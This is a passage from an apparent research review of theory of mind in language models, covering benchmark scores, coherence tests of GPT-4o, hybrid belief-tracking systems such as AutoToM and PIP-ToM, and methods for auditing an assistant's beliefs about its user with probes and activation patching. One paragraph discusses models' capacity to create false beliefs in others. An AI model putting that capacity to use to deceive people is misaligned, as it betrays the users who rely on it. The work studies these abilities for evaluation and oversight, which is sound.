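| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |

Two of the models do slightly better at fifth order than at fourth, but this probably doesn't reflect deeper reasoning. The fifth-order answer usually depends on one of the earliest events in the story, so a model may answer correctly just by naming an early location.

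Models do much better when they reason before answering. Step-by-step prompting raised the average fourth-order score on the prose stories to 39%, and extended thinking raised it to 60.5%. Tests that use only direct answers therefore underestimate what these models can do, but even with extended thinking the models got about two in five fourth-order questions wrong.

In a small pilot study with three stories, people did even worse than the models, answering only 6.7% of the fourth-order questions correctly, compared with 41.7% of control questions that allowed a shortcut. However, people couldn't reread the stories while answering, whereas the models had the full text, so the study doesn't show whether people or models reason better about beliefs when both can check the text.

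### Two worlds with the same structure

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, argue that a high test score is not enough to show theory of mind, which requires a single model of how mental states cause behaviour. They propose three requirements: predictions should follow systematically from beliefs, desires and costs (coherence), the same principles should apply in different settings (abstractness), and predictions of actions should agree with explanations of them (consistency).

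In ContainerWorld, a test of coherence, Jason stands in a room next to a closed box, with a covered basket in the opposite corner, about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside them, but he has a belief about what each contains, and he likes at least one of the fruits. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open.

Jason's beliefs and tastes can combine in 27 ways, and crossing the room to the basket makes sense in only four. In those four, he likes just one fruit, thinks the box contains only the other, and thinks the basket contains some of the fruit he likes. Always answering "box" would therefore be right 85% of the time. GPT-4o did more than always answer "box", since its predictions agreed best with a rule-based model that combined beliefs, desires and effort. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o may have a coherent theory of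 mind.

To test whether GPT-4o applied the same abstract principles in different settings, the researchers moved the problem to a film festival. In MovieWorld, one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or a mixture of the two. Jason has beliefs about the films and likes at least one of the genres. The earlier film corresponds to the box in the original problem, and the later one to the basket. If GPT-4o used the same principles in both worlds, its answers in one should predict its answers in the other.

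| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two worlds |
|---|---|
| Jason's action | 0.48 |
| His beliefs, given his desires and action | 0.78 |
| His desires, given his beliefs and action | 0.18 |
| His beliefs and desires together, given his action | 0.39 |

Only the inferences about beliefs carried over well. The low correlation for desires counts particularly against a single theory, because the model inferred different tastes from choices that were supposed to be equivalent.

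The two worlds are not quite equivalent, though, so a sensible person might answer differently in some cases. Someone who likes apples but not oranges can take an apple from a mixed box and leave the oranges, whereas someone who likes action but not romance can't watch only half of an action romance. Waiting 85 more minutes may also matter more, or less, than walking 50 steps. The researchers deliberately did not use human answers as their standard, so we don't know what correlations people would produce.

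The consistency test avoids this problem because it compares the model with itself in a single world. Suppose GPT-4o predicts that Jason will cross the room 90% of the time if he thinks the box has only the fruit he dislikes, and 5% of the time otherwise. If the two beliefs are equally likely to begin with and he crosses the room, Bayes' rule gives

P(disliked fruit in box | crosses) = 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05) ≈ 95%

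If the model instead gives 50% when asked directly what Jason believes, its explanation doesn't fit its own predictions. Muchovej and colleagues inverted GPT-4o's predictions in this way and found that the results did not closely match its direct inferences in either world.

The researchers also tried a more lenient test that does not assume Bayesian reasoning. They gave the model the beliefs and desires it had inferred from an action and checked whether it then predicted that action. Many mental states can explain one action, so a consistent model should nearly always pass. GPT-4o again fell short. The researchers conclude that its predictions and explanations are unrelated, but the lenient test shows only that they sometimes conflict.

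All of these results come from one version of GPT-4o, released in May 2024 and tested that November. Muchovej and colleagues expect other models to behave similarly, but their study doesn't establish whether the models of late 2026 do. Running the same three tests on them would be more informative than another benchmark score.

### Stating a belief and acting on it

A model has literal theory of mind if it can correctly state what another agent thinks or will do, and functional theory of mind if it can act well on that information. In rock paper scissors, a player who correctly says that an opponent always chooses rock, but then chooses scissors, has only literal theory of mind. In a 2024 position paper, Matthew Riemer and colleagues argued that theory-of-mind benchmarks are "broken" for language models because most of them measure only literal ability. SimpleToM, which Yuling Gu and colleagues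 released the same year, tests both whether models can infer a mental state and whether they can apply it.

#### Making someone believe something

Slater and colleagues measured this gap by giving each model the same problem in two forms. In one, the model read a story and answered questions about the characters' beliefs. In the other, it received those beliefs as goals and had to bring them about by moving objects and directing the characters, who always obeyed. For example, to give Sally a false belief about the marble, the model could send her out of the room before moving it.

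There were 120 goals in five settings, including a hospital and a wedding reception. The table shows the percentage of the 440 false-belief tasks that each model passed, calculated from the published counts. To pass in either form, a model had to get every part of the task right.

| Model | Answering questions | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
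| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

Three of the models could usually describe the beliefs but often failed to produce them. Producing them also requires planning, because a step that achieves one goal can undo another. The models therefore fell short both because they failed to use what they knew about beliefs and because they made ordinary planning errors.

GPT-5 shows no such gap, but how well it answers questions about a situation does little to predict whether it will act successfully in the same situation. It passed 74 tasks only by acting, 62 only by answering questions, and 276 both ways. The last figure is close to the 269 we would expect if the two results were unrelated.

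GPT-5 was also the only model to outperform the 40 human participants, who used a click-and-drag version of the task. But its success rate varied more between settings, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points compared with 1 for people. Moving the same problem from a hospital to a hotel should not affect performance, so this variation suggests that GPT-5's ability is less general than its average success rate implies.

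All the models found it harder to create false beliefs than true ones, which Slater and colleagues consider a good sign for safety. But the difference was much smaller for GPT-5 than for most of the others, so the reassurance may not last as models improve. The test also gave the models no reason to deceive anyone, so it doesn't measure whether they would choose to create false beliefs.

#### Outguessing an opponent

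*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested functional ability with two competitive games. In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. Each model played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that took into account what the employee expected it to do. Some models also played a version in which they had to predict the employer's choice before making their own.

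| Player | Average points per round | Average when predicting first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 27 | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | No better than chance |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |

GPT-5's score did not differ significantly from people's. Predicting first helped the other three models, but DeepSeek and Gemini improved even though their predictions were useless. Their gains are therefore weak evidence that they had been failing to use what they knew about the employer. Without predicting first, DeepSeek shirked in almost 99% of rounds, which is easy for an opponent to exploit. Much of its gain probably came from playing less predictably, not from understanding the employer better.

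The other game was rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned at three different depths. The simplest did not model the player, and the most sophisticated predicted how the player would respond to the program's past moves. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three. It also did better as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse.

Sohail and colleagues estimated how deeply each player was reasoning by fitting a model of the player's changing beliefs about the opponent to the sequence of moves. GPT-5 usually seemed to reason one level deeper than its opponent, which is the best response. People did this clearly only against the simplest program.

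It isn't clear that GPT-5 won because it adapted its depth of reasoning. Among both people and GPT-5's runs, those that adapted correctly more often did not score significantly higher. The analysis also excluded almost half of the rounds, in which no belief about the opponent was dominant in the fitted model. People had three seconds for each move, whereas GPT-5 could deliberate and had the record of earlier moves in its prompt.

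### Recurring failures

#### Responding to surface cues

In Ullman's corrected report, GPT-3.5 had to complete a sentence about what Sam loves eating in the story about the transparent bag. It favoured "popcorn", the right answer, at 58%, but when an earlier version of the prompt accidentally included an extra space before one sentence, it favoured "chocolate" at 53%. This kind of failure shows when the answer changes with a detail that has no bearing on anyone's belief, or stays the same when a relevant detail changes.

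A cue can also be relevant but too weak. In an example from *MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2026), Noor believes she is using oat milk. Tasting almond in the foam gives her good reason to change her mind, but a carton of almond milk nearby doesn't. A model treated the carton as sufficient. Among 18 models tested with a single cue and no distractor, the best score was 86% for judging whether a belief should change and 75% for identifying the resulting belief. Three graduate students scored about 94% on both, though three people are too few for a firm comparison.

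#### Leaking the truth into a character's belief

With the "goes to get" wording, OLMo 2 7B was right in all the stories where the character saw the move but in only 4% of those where the character missed it, so it was nearly always just reporting where the object was. As in the Sally story, the sign of this error is that the wrong answer about the character's belief matches the facts.

The carton of almond milk could lead a model to the same wrong answer as the actual contents of Noor's pitcher, since both are almond milk. Researchers could separate the two explanations by replacing the carton with one of soy milk. If the model then answers that Noor believes the pitcher contains soy milk, it is relying on the carton, whereas if it still answers almond, it is relying on what the pitcher actually contains.

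Models can also attribute one character's belief to another. In HOPTOM, when either of two open-weight models got a second-order question wrong, it usually gave the belief of the last person named. For example, when asked where Anne thinks Sally will look, such a model would say where Sally will actually look.

#### Giving explanations that don't fit the predictions

GPT-3.5 gave conflicting answers about the transparent bag. It completed the sentence about Sam's belief with "chocolate", but its description of her delight at finding the bag implied that she had found popcorn. Each answer makes sense alone, but Sam can't believe both. To detect this kind of conflict, a tester can ask the model what belief lies behind an action, then state that belief in a new prompt and check whether the model predicts the same action.

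Asking a model for all the characters' beliefs can reveal conflicts that a single question hides. In an example from *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026), Alice moves a ball from a box to a basket while Bob is away. A model correctly predicts that Bob will look in the box, but is wrong about what Bob thinks Alice believes. Bob missed the move, so he should assume that Alice also thinks the ball is in the box.

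Bawatneh and colleagues asked models to list every relevant belief in 895 stories. The best score was 61.6% on a measure that penalises both missing beliefs and wrongly listed ones. However, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the reference lists, after the researchers had checked its work on 21 human-annotated stories. Some answers scored as errors may therefore differ from its lists without being wrong.

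#### Knowing without acting

GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choice in the inspection game better than chance when asked to. When the prompt didn't ask for a prediction, the model shirked in about 95% of rounds and scored a third less than when asked for one. It seemed to use its ability to predict the employer only when prompted. This failure shows when a model says something correct about another agent but acts in a way that would make sense only if the statement were false.

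A model can also act badly because it plans poorly or doesn't know the rules. Stating the other agent's belief in the prompt can help separate these causes. If the model then acts well, it had probably failed to infer the belief or to consider it. If it still acts badly, inferring the belief correctly would not have helped.

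## Language models with explicit belief tracking added

Language models sometimes report where an object is instead of where a character thinks it is. To reduce such errors, developers can add a more dependable component to do part of the reasoning, such as a list of what each character saw or a program that applies Bayes' rule. These hybrids differ mainly in how much the added component does, which ranges from only removing events a character did not see from the story to carrying out the whole inference with probabilities supplied by the language model.

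Developers have tested many of these systems on ToMi, BigToM and Hi-ToM, and on two benchmarks made with VirtualHome, a simulator of household life. MMToM-QA has 134 videos of a person searching a home for an object, with 600 two-choice questions, half about what the person believes and half about what they want. MuMA-ToM has 225 episodes in which people also talk to each other. Its 900 questions are about what someone believes, whether they are helping or hindering another person, and what they think the other person wants. Text-only systems receive a written account of each video.

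### Filtering the story

SimToM, from 2024, has a language model cut a story down to the events one character knows about, and then answer from the shortened version. If Noor didn't see the milk being swapped, the shortened version doesn't mention almond milk, so the model can't mistakenly include it in her beliefs. PercepToM, from the same year, has the model first infer who perceived each event and then what those people would believe.

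*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) ran SimToM with GPT-4o. SimToM raised accuracy on Hi-ToM from 50% to 71%, and on the fourth-order questions from 25% to 57.5%.

The filter works only if the model can tell what the character saw. Some BigToM questions don't state this, and the model must infer the character's belief from an action. On these, SimToM was right 75% of the time when the belief was false but only 25% when it was true, compared with 62% and 63.5% for GPT-4o alone. SimToM therefore chose the outdated belief in three quarters of cases, whether or not the action supported it. The filter had probably removed the event from most of these stories, along with the evidence that the action provided.

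Filtering also does little for questions about goals. On those in MMToM-QA, SimToM scored 26%, compared with 32% for GPT-4o alone.

### Belief graphs and planning code

SymbolicToM, from 2023, keeps graphs of what the characters believe, including what they believe about each other. With GPT-4o it scored 98.6% on ToMi, compared with 77% for GPT-4o alone. But its rules for building the graphs rely on ToMi's fixed actions and sentence patterns. On Hi-ToM it scored 44.5%, which is worse than using no graphs.

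PDDL-Mind, from 2026, has a language model translate the story into the Planning Domain Definition Language, which defines each kind of action by the conditions it needs and the changes it makes. The translation also records who saw or heard what. A program checks every step of the translation against the action definitions. This check would reject a translation in which Anne takes the marble out of a drawer it was never in, but it wouldn't detect that a translation had left out Sally watching through the keyhole, because the story is possible either way.

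Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* that PDDL-Mind with GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MuMA-ToM and 88.4% on MMToM-QA. On the questions about helping and hindering, it scored 92%, the best result of any automatic system in their comparison. It used only text, so its input differed somewhat from its competitors'. Still, these scores suggest that a reliable record of events can give a language model much of what it needs to answer such questions, without any Bayesian inference.

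Ying and colleagues, whose inverse planner also runs on code from a language model, sampled programs until one ran to completion. This removes broken code, but a program can run to completion and still misstate the rules of a game.

### Inverse planning with a language model's estimates

Two early hybrids, BIP-ALM and LIMP, use a language model to estimate action probabilities for an inverse planner, whose variables their designers fix in advance. BIP-ALM represents these variables with hand-written symbols, and LIMP uses ordinary language. Both are built on the assumption that someone is looking for an object in a home. When Zhang and colleagues ran them with GPT-4o on Hi-ToM, where this assumption doesn't hold, BIP-ALM scored 14.5% and LIMP scored 6.5%.

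In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) use the language model to propose the hypotheses too. The model then estimates how likely each available action would be if a given hypothesis were true. After the person acts, ordinary code applies Bayes' rule.

In the first test, someone walks through a series of rooms looking for lunch. They pass up a Mexican restaurant, see from a later room that the Japanese restaurant is closed, and turn back to eat Chinese food. The natural conclusion is that they like Japanese food best and Chinese food second. The hybrid gave this hypothesis, one of 20, a probability of 48%. GPT-4o gave it 12% when told to reason step by step and 1% when asked directly. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person still turned back, the hybrid's probability for the same hypothesis dropped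 to 0.3%.

Gelpí and colleagues then tried seven language models on ten such walks and compared their answters with those of an exact Bayesian model. All seven models' answers correlated significantly with the exact ones when code did the final calculation, but only three models' answers did when the language model did it. Using code made no difference to GPT-4o, which can do the arithmetic, but helped some of the smaller models a great deal.

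The method also scored 67.5% on the goal questions in MMToM-QA, compared with 34% for GPT-4 alone. In one category, where the person's beliefs change during the search, GPT-4 got only 2.7% right. Random guessing would score 50%, so GPT-4 was making the same mistake nearly every time. It may have been naming whatever the person had just found. But if Mary opens a cabinet that contains chips and closes it again, she probably wasn't looking for chips. The hybrid method, which has to estimate how likely someone looking for chips would be to close the cabinet, scored 80% in this category.

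### How AutoToM chooses what to model

AutoToM, which Zhang and colleagues built, leaves even the choice of variables to the system. It answers a question in five steps:

1. A language model extracts the states, actions and utterances from the story and arranges them on a timeline.
2. It proposes the smallest set of mental variables that could answer the question, using only the last moment on the timeline.
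3. It suggests a few possible values for each variable and drops those that seem unlikely.
4. It estimates each conditional probability, such as the chance of an action given a belief and a goal. Ordinary calculation combines the estimates into a posterior.
5. If the result is too uncertain, AutoToM tries adding a goal, a belief, an observation or a belief about another person's beliefs, and keeps the addition that helps most. If none helps enough, it includes an earlier moment and repeats the process.

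To decide when to stop, it calculates the utility of a model M for a question q:

U(M, q) = −H(P(q | X)) − α · |M|

X is the extracted evidence and |M| is the number of hidden mental variables. Each variable lowers U by α, which is 0.02. H is the entropy of the probabilities assigned to the possible answers, −Σ p · ln p. It is zero when one answer is certain and grows as the probabilities become more even. AutoToM accepts an answer when U is above −0.693.

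In one example, a florist called Kavya arranges a bouquet with some roses, and the question is whether she believes they are fresh. The first model's utility is too low, so AutoToM moves to one that includes Kavya's observations, belief and goal. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet is unlikely to use roses she thinks have wilted, so the probability that Kavya believes they are fresh rises to 97%. The entropy is then 0.135 and the penalty for the three hidden variables is 0.06, which gives a utility of −0.195. AutoToM stops and answers "fresh".

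The threshold is fairly loose. It equals the score of a 50:50 split between two answers before any complexity penalty, so a model with three hidden variables passes once it assigns about 67% probability to either answer. Utility measures confidence, not accuracy, so AutoToM stops at a confident answer whether or not it is correct.

#### Results on five benchmarks

The table shows accuracy in percent. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking was the best of the reasoning models in the comparison.

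| Benchmark | GPT-4o alone | SimToM with GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | AutoToM with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 77.0 | 79.9 | 78.0 | 88.3 |
| BigToM | 82.4 | 77.5 | 82.8 | 86.9 |
| MMToM-QA | 44.0 | 51.0 | 54.0 | 75.5 |
| MuMA-ToM | 63.6 | 47.6 | 82.6 | 81.4 |
| Hi-ToM | 50.0 | 71.0 | 73.5 | 72.5 |
| Average | 63.4 | 65.4 | 74.2 | 80.9 |

A second set of published results puts AutoToM at 83.0% on MMToM-QA, which raises its average to 82.4%.

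AutoToM outperformed GPT-4o on every benchmark, but much of its lead over the reasoning model comes from MMToM-QA. Without that benchmark, AutoToM averages 82.3% and the reasoning model 79.2%. On Hi-ToM, AutoToM barely beat SimToM, which only filters the story. Full Bayesian inference seems to help most when the question is about a goal and the evidence is a long series of actions.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the system with parts switched off. Looking only at the last moment lowered the average to 68.7%, and always using the same full set of variables lowered it to 72.0%. Including the whole timeline from the start lowered it to 78.0% and nearly doubled the text processed. In one MMToM-QA story with 23 actions, the last action is enough to infer what Mark believes. He wants salmon and is about to open the microwave, so he presumably thinks the salmon is in there.

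AutoToM's probabilities can also guide action. In a simulated household, a helper had to infer another agent's goal and help it finish sooner. The other agent finished its tasks 27.7% faster when the helper used AutoToM's estimates, compared with 6.8% for GPT-4o's estimates and 6.3% for goals chosen at random. The researchers left the reasoning models out of this test because they took more than a minute per step.

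### Who had the evidence, and what it supports

Liao and colleagues argue that a hybrid needs more than a record of who saw what. Suppose Mary knows that the carrot is not in the fridge but tells Michael that it is. Michael heard her, so he may now believe it is there. But her statement doesn't show where the carrot is, and given what she knows, it suggests that she is misleading him. A system that records "the carrot is in the fridge" as a fact will conclude that she is being helpful.

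Their system, PIP-ToM, therefore applies three conditions before an event can affect a judgment. The person in question must have had access to it, its source must suit the judgment, and it must bear on the particular belief or goal. PIP-ToM then adjusts the probability estimates of an underlying inverse planner:

new estimate = min(1, old estimate × Φ)

Φ is above 1 if the evidence supports the hypothesis, below 1 if it contradicts the hypothesis, and 1 if it does neither. For the hypothesis that the carrot is in a particular cupboard, Φ is below 1 if Michael has searched that cupboard and found it empty, and 1 if he has never opened it.

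#### A test with unseen moves

To test the access records, the researchers adapted 50 Hi-ToM scenarios. In each, a character sees an object in one place, and someone then moves it to one of two other places while the character either watches or doesn't. For each of the four resulting versions, the systems had to say where the object was and where the character thought it was.

| System, all with GPT-4o | Right about the object | Right about the belief | All four beliefs right |
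|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 100% | 57% | 6% |
| AutoToM | 99% | 57.5% | 18% |
| PIP-ToM without access records | 100% | 61% | 12% |
| PIP-ToM | 100% | 98.5% | 96% |

When a character did not see the object being moved, adding the access records raised PIP-ToM's accuracy about the character's beliefs from 22% to 99%. All 78 errors without the records gave the object's real location. This is the clearest evidence that a hybrid can keep what is true separate from what a character believes.

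However, the 22% is the score of PIP-ToM with a part removed, not of GPT-4o alone. GPT-4o was right about both unseen moves in 32% of the scenarios, so its accuracy on those moves was at least 32%. All the systems received a complete and correct list of events. The result shows that PIP-ToM, much like the robots Leonardo and Pepper, reasons well from such a record. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested it on records with errors.

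The rules about what evidence supports mattered more for intentions. Removing them lowered accuracy on MuMA-ToM's questions about helping and hindering from 84% to 68%, while removing the access records made almost no difference. On MMToM-QA's goal questions, PIP-ToM's score fell from 90% to 76% without the access records and to 70.5% without the rules.

### Stronger and weaker language models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so gains over it may be weak evidence of gains over newer models. Liao and colleagues repeated the benchmark tests with GPT-5.4, a 2026 model. The table gives accuracy in percent.

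| Questions | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with PIP-ToM | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with PIP-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuMA-ToM, beliefs | 85.3 | 96.7 | 89.7 | 98.0 |
| MuMA-ToM, helping or hindering | 57.0 | 84.3 | 84.7 | 89.0 |
| MuMA-ToM, beliefs about goals | 48.3 | 96.7 | 82.0 | 96.7 |
| MMToM-QA, beliefs | 55.7 | 99.7 | 98.0 | 99.7 |
| MMToM-QA, goals | 32.3 | 90.3 | 49.7 | 91.3 |
| Hi-ToM | 50.0 | 95.0 | 87.0 | 95.5 |

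PIP-ToM adds less to the newer model, GPT-5.4, than to the older one. The gain falls from 45 points to 8.5 on Hi-ToM, and from 44 to less than 2 on MMToM-QA's belief questions. The exception is inferring goals from actions, where GPT-5.4 alone did no better than guessing between two answers and PIP-ToM added more than 40 points. With PIP-ToM, the newer model was at most about 5 points ahead of the older one in any row of the results. So far, the case for adding explicit belief tracking is weakening as models improve, but the case for explicit goal inference still looks strong.

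These figures probably overstate how well PIP-ToM works. Its rules for reading questions and routing evidence are specific to each benchmark's question types, and a new kind of mental state may need new rules. Hi-ToM's official answers also contain errors, as You and colleagues found. GPT-5.4 is older than GPT-6 Sol, which still got most deeply nested questions wrong when it answered directly. A comparison on You and colleagues' harder test would be more informative than another on Hi-ToM.

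With weak models, added structure can make things worse. Liao and colleagues ran AutoToM and PIP-ToM with two open models of 8 billion parameters each:

| Base model | Benchmark | Alone | With AutoToM | With PIP-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | MuMA-ToM | 48.3% | 37.8% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | MMToM-QA | 58.2% | 65.0% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Hi-ToM | 53.0% | 39.0% | 87.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | MuMA-ToM | 47.8% | 30.1% | 83.9% |
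| InternVL3.5-8B | MMToM-QA | 35.0% | 62.7% | 87.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Hi-ToM | 44.0% | 34.5% | 79.5% |

AutoToM lowered both models' scores on MuMA-ToM and Hi-ToM, although Gelpí and colleagues found that small models benefit most from having code do the final calculation. They gave every model the same hypotheses and a clear description of each room, so the model only had to estimate how likely each action was. AutoToM also relies on the model to read the story, choose the variables and suggest their values. If an answer depends on ten such judgments and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, all ten will be right in only about 60% of cases. PIP-ToM's hand-written rules replace some of these judgments, which may be why it helped the same two models so much.

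### Failures particular to hybrids

#### Bad hypotheses

A language model can suggest possibilities that a designer would never have listed, but it can also miss the true one or suggest stereotypes. Gelpí and colleagues warn that the calculation could make biased hypotheses look rational. Multiple-choice benchmarks hide much of this problem because the right answer is always among the options.

Gelpí and colleagues tried one case without supplied options. Carol watches her colleague Alice choose food on four occasions and has to guess what Alice likes. Alice picks Thai food once, and illness or a lack of choice explains the other three meals. The hybrid proposed its own 20 hypotheses and gave a combined probability of 37% to two of Alice's true preferences, Thai and Indian food. GPT-4o alone gave them 5% and put 62% on plain or comfort food. This is encouraging, but it is a single story,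 and the hybrid still put most of its probability on other hypotheses.

AutoToM can also leave out an entire variable. If it omits what Kavya wants, further calculation about her beliefs will not add that information.

#### Poor likelihoods

Applying Bayes' rule to a language model's estimates assumes that they are real probabilities. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such numbers can be trusted, using typed decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each. On 11,117 questions from nine theory-of-mind benchmarks, the best of these models, Jev, averaged 73.2%, slightly ahead of GPT-3.5 at 71.6% and GPT-5.6-Luna at 70.9%. Without the benchmarks' control questions, GPT-3.5 was ahead of Jev.

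Jev's high confidence was much more reliable on the ToMATO benchmark than on SimpleToM. Among answers to which it gave a probability of at least 90%, 1.8% were wrong on ToMATO and 34.9% were wrong on SimpleToM. Jev was this confident in about 47% of cases on both benchmarks, so a developer couldn't have spotted the difference without the correct answers.

Multiplication makes such errors worse. If a hybrid starts from even odds and combines two independent pieces of evidence, giving each 90% confidence, it will be 98.8% sure of its conclusion. If the right figure for each piece was 65%, it should have been only about 78% sure. Developers can fix this by measuring how often the estimates are right on each kind of task and correcting them before using them.

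A wrong explanation can also lead a model to change a correct answer. Chung and colleagues took questions that Jev had previously answered correctly and attached a supporting reason to each option. Jev got 99% right when each reason matched its option, but only 25% when they swapped the reasons for the correct option and an incorrect one. A hybrid that passes its intermediate conclusions to a model for the final answer could fail in the same way if those conclusions are wrong.

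#### Extraction errors

Every hybrid starts by turning a story or scene into a list of events, and later steps can't recover information lost in this step. When Ying and colleagues applied AutoToM to pictures of mazes and food trucks, they first had a model describe each scene in words. The descriptions were so often wrong or incomplete that AutoToM's inferences were unreliable. Their own system avoided this by identifying the contents of each grid square separately, which works only for scenes drawn on a grid.

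An extraction error shows up as a sensible argument about events that didn't happen. A person can catch the error by comparing the list of events with the story, which is much easier than checking the probabilities.

#### Cost

With GPT-4o, AutoToM called the model about 30 times and processed about 11,000 tokens per question. PIP-ToM used fewer tokens than AutoToM on MMToM-QA but nearly twice as many on Hi-ToM. With InternVL3.5-8B, AutoToM used 323,000 tokens per Hi-ToM question, 27 times as many as with GPT-4o, and still did worse than InternVL3.5-8B alone. A sharp rise in token use may be a sign that the base model is too weak for the method.

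### Training the inference back into a network

One way to cut the cost is to use explicit inference only during training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, have a small multimodal language model watch someone act and write down several hypotheses about their goals or beliefs, each with a probability. A planner or another language model then estimates how likely the person's actions would be under each hypothesis. Nobody has to label what the person was really thinking. The reward is

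R = Σᵢ qᵢ · ln[P(actions | mᵢ) · P(mᵢ)] − Σᵢ qᵢ · ln qᵢ

where mᵢ is a hypothesis, P(mᵢ) is its prior and qᵢ is the probability that the model gave it. The first sum favours hypotheses that are plausible and explain the actions, and the second favours keeping several of them open.

Suppose the likelihood times the prior is 0.4 for one hypothesis and 0.1 for the only other. Bayes' rule then gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. The model's reward is −0.69 if it reports these probabilities, and −0.92 if it either puts all its probability on the first hypothesis or splits it evenly. The training therefore discourages both overconfidence and excessive caution.

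After training, the model produces its hypotheses and probabilities in one pass, without the planner. On tasks in a grid world and a simulated household, it was significantly faster and more accurate than methods that run explicit inference for each question. In a further study, a small open model trained this way helped human users in real time.

The trained model can only be as good as whatever scored its hypotheses. If the planner assumes that people take efficient routes, the model will learn to misread habits and wrong turns as the planner does. The trained model is also harder to check than a hybrid. Its hypotheses are still in plain words, but it doesn't produce the list of likelihoods that would show why one of them was given a probability of 80%.

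### Deciding whether to think about minds at all

*Mind Your Theory*, a 2024 position paper by Eitan Wagner and colleagues, raises a more basic objection. To use theory of mind, an agent must first decide whether a situation calls for it and how many layers of belief to consider, and then make the inference. The paper argues that AI research, including work on add-ons for language models, concentrates on the second step and usually presents it as a fixed logic puzzle.

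AutoToM partly addresses this, since it chooses its own variables and depth of nesting. But it does so after reading a question such as "Where does Alex think Sally thinks Anne thinks the milk is?", which names the people and reveals the depth. A household assistant gets no such question and has to notice that its user missed something, just as GPT-4.1 would have had to think about the employer in the inspection game without being prompted to.

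Modelling minds can also lower accuracy on questions that don't require it. ToMi includes questions about where an object really is, which require no theory of mind. GPT-4o answered all of them correctly on its own, but 93% correctly with AutoToM.

A fair test would mix situations where another person's beliefs matter with situations where they don't, give the agent no hint which is which, and penalize it for every inference. The treasure hunt described earlier, in which players were penalized slightly for watching each other, was a similar test for goals. None of the benchmarks in the tables above tests reasoning about beliefs this way.

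## Checking what an agent thinks another believes

Even an assistant that considers its user's beliefs at the right moment may get them wrong, and someone then has to find out why. Suppose a client call moves from 2 pm to 4 pm, and the assistant announces the change in a team channel that Ruth left last week. At noon she writes that she will finish the slides over lunch and asks what else she needs for the call. The assistant lists some documents but doesn't mention the new time, as though she already knew it. An audit of this mistake has four questions to answer:

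1. Can the auditor read what the assistant takes Ruth to believe?
2. Does changing that attributed belief change the reply?
3. Is it the only path by which Ruth's state of mind affects the reply?
4. Does the reading stay accurate in new situations?

To answer the third question, the auditor fixes the attributed belief at some value b and varies only the evidence about what Ruth heard, such as whether she was in the channel. If there is no other path, the reply should not respond to the evidence:

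P(reply | belief set to b, evidence e) = P(reply | belief set to b, evidence e′)

If the two sides differ, the assistant has a second estimate, stored elsewhere, of what Ruth knows. A system can pass the first two tests and still fail this one.

### One mistake in three systems

In a system with a hand-built belief record, the auditor looks up Ruth's entry and finds "call: 4 pm", with the reason "posted in channel". Changing the entry to 2 pm and running the request again should make the assistant mention the new time, 4 pm. The auditor can then search the code for any other rule that uses the message history. The fault is a rule that assumes everyone on the team reads every post, so the developer changes it to check who was in the channel. The new rule will still fail if Ruth was in the channel but never opened the message.

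In a hybrid that applies Bayes' rule, suppose the language model gives a 90% prior probability that Ruth saw the post. It also estimates that someone who expects the call at 4 pm would write her message 20% of the time, and someone who expects it at 2 pm would do so 60% of the time. The probability that she expects it at 4 pm is then

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 75%

An auditor can check this calculation in seconds, but it doesn't show why the prior was 90%. A prior of 10% would have given 4%. AutoToM, the hybrid built by Zhang and colleagues, gets all its conditional probabilities from a language model in this way, so an auditor would have to test those probabilities against cases with known answers.

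For the hybrid, the answer to the third question depends on what produces the reply. If a fixed rule decides from the 75% alone whether to mention the new time, there is no other path to the reply. If a language model writes the reply with the whole conversation in its prompt, it can make its own estimate of what Ruth knows and use that instead of the calculated one.

A plain language model has no entry for Ruth's beliefs that the auditor can look up. The auditor can ask it what time Ruth expects the call, but the model computes that answer when asked and may not have computed it while writing its reply. To look inside the model, the auditor needs access to its activations and many pairs of conversations that differ only in whether the user heard some piece of news. A probe trained on the activations from these conversations may detect whether the user heard the news. The auditor can then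 copy activations from a conversation in which Ruth missed the news into the one that went wrong, and see whether the reply now mentions the new time. If it does, the auditor has found one path by which this information affects the reply, but there may be others.

| Question | Belief record | Hybrid | Plain language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the auditor read the belief? | Yes, in the entry | Yes, but not the reasons for its inputs | Only with a probe, or by asking |
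| Does changing it change the reply? | Edit the entry and rerun | Edit the probability and rerun | Patch or steer, with possible side effects |
| Is it the only path? | The code shows this | Only if later steps can't see the conversation | Current methods can't establish this |
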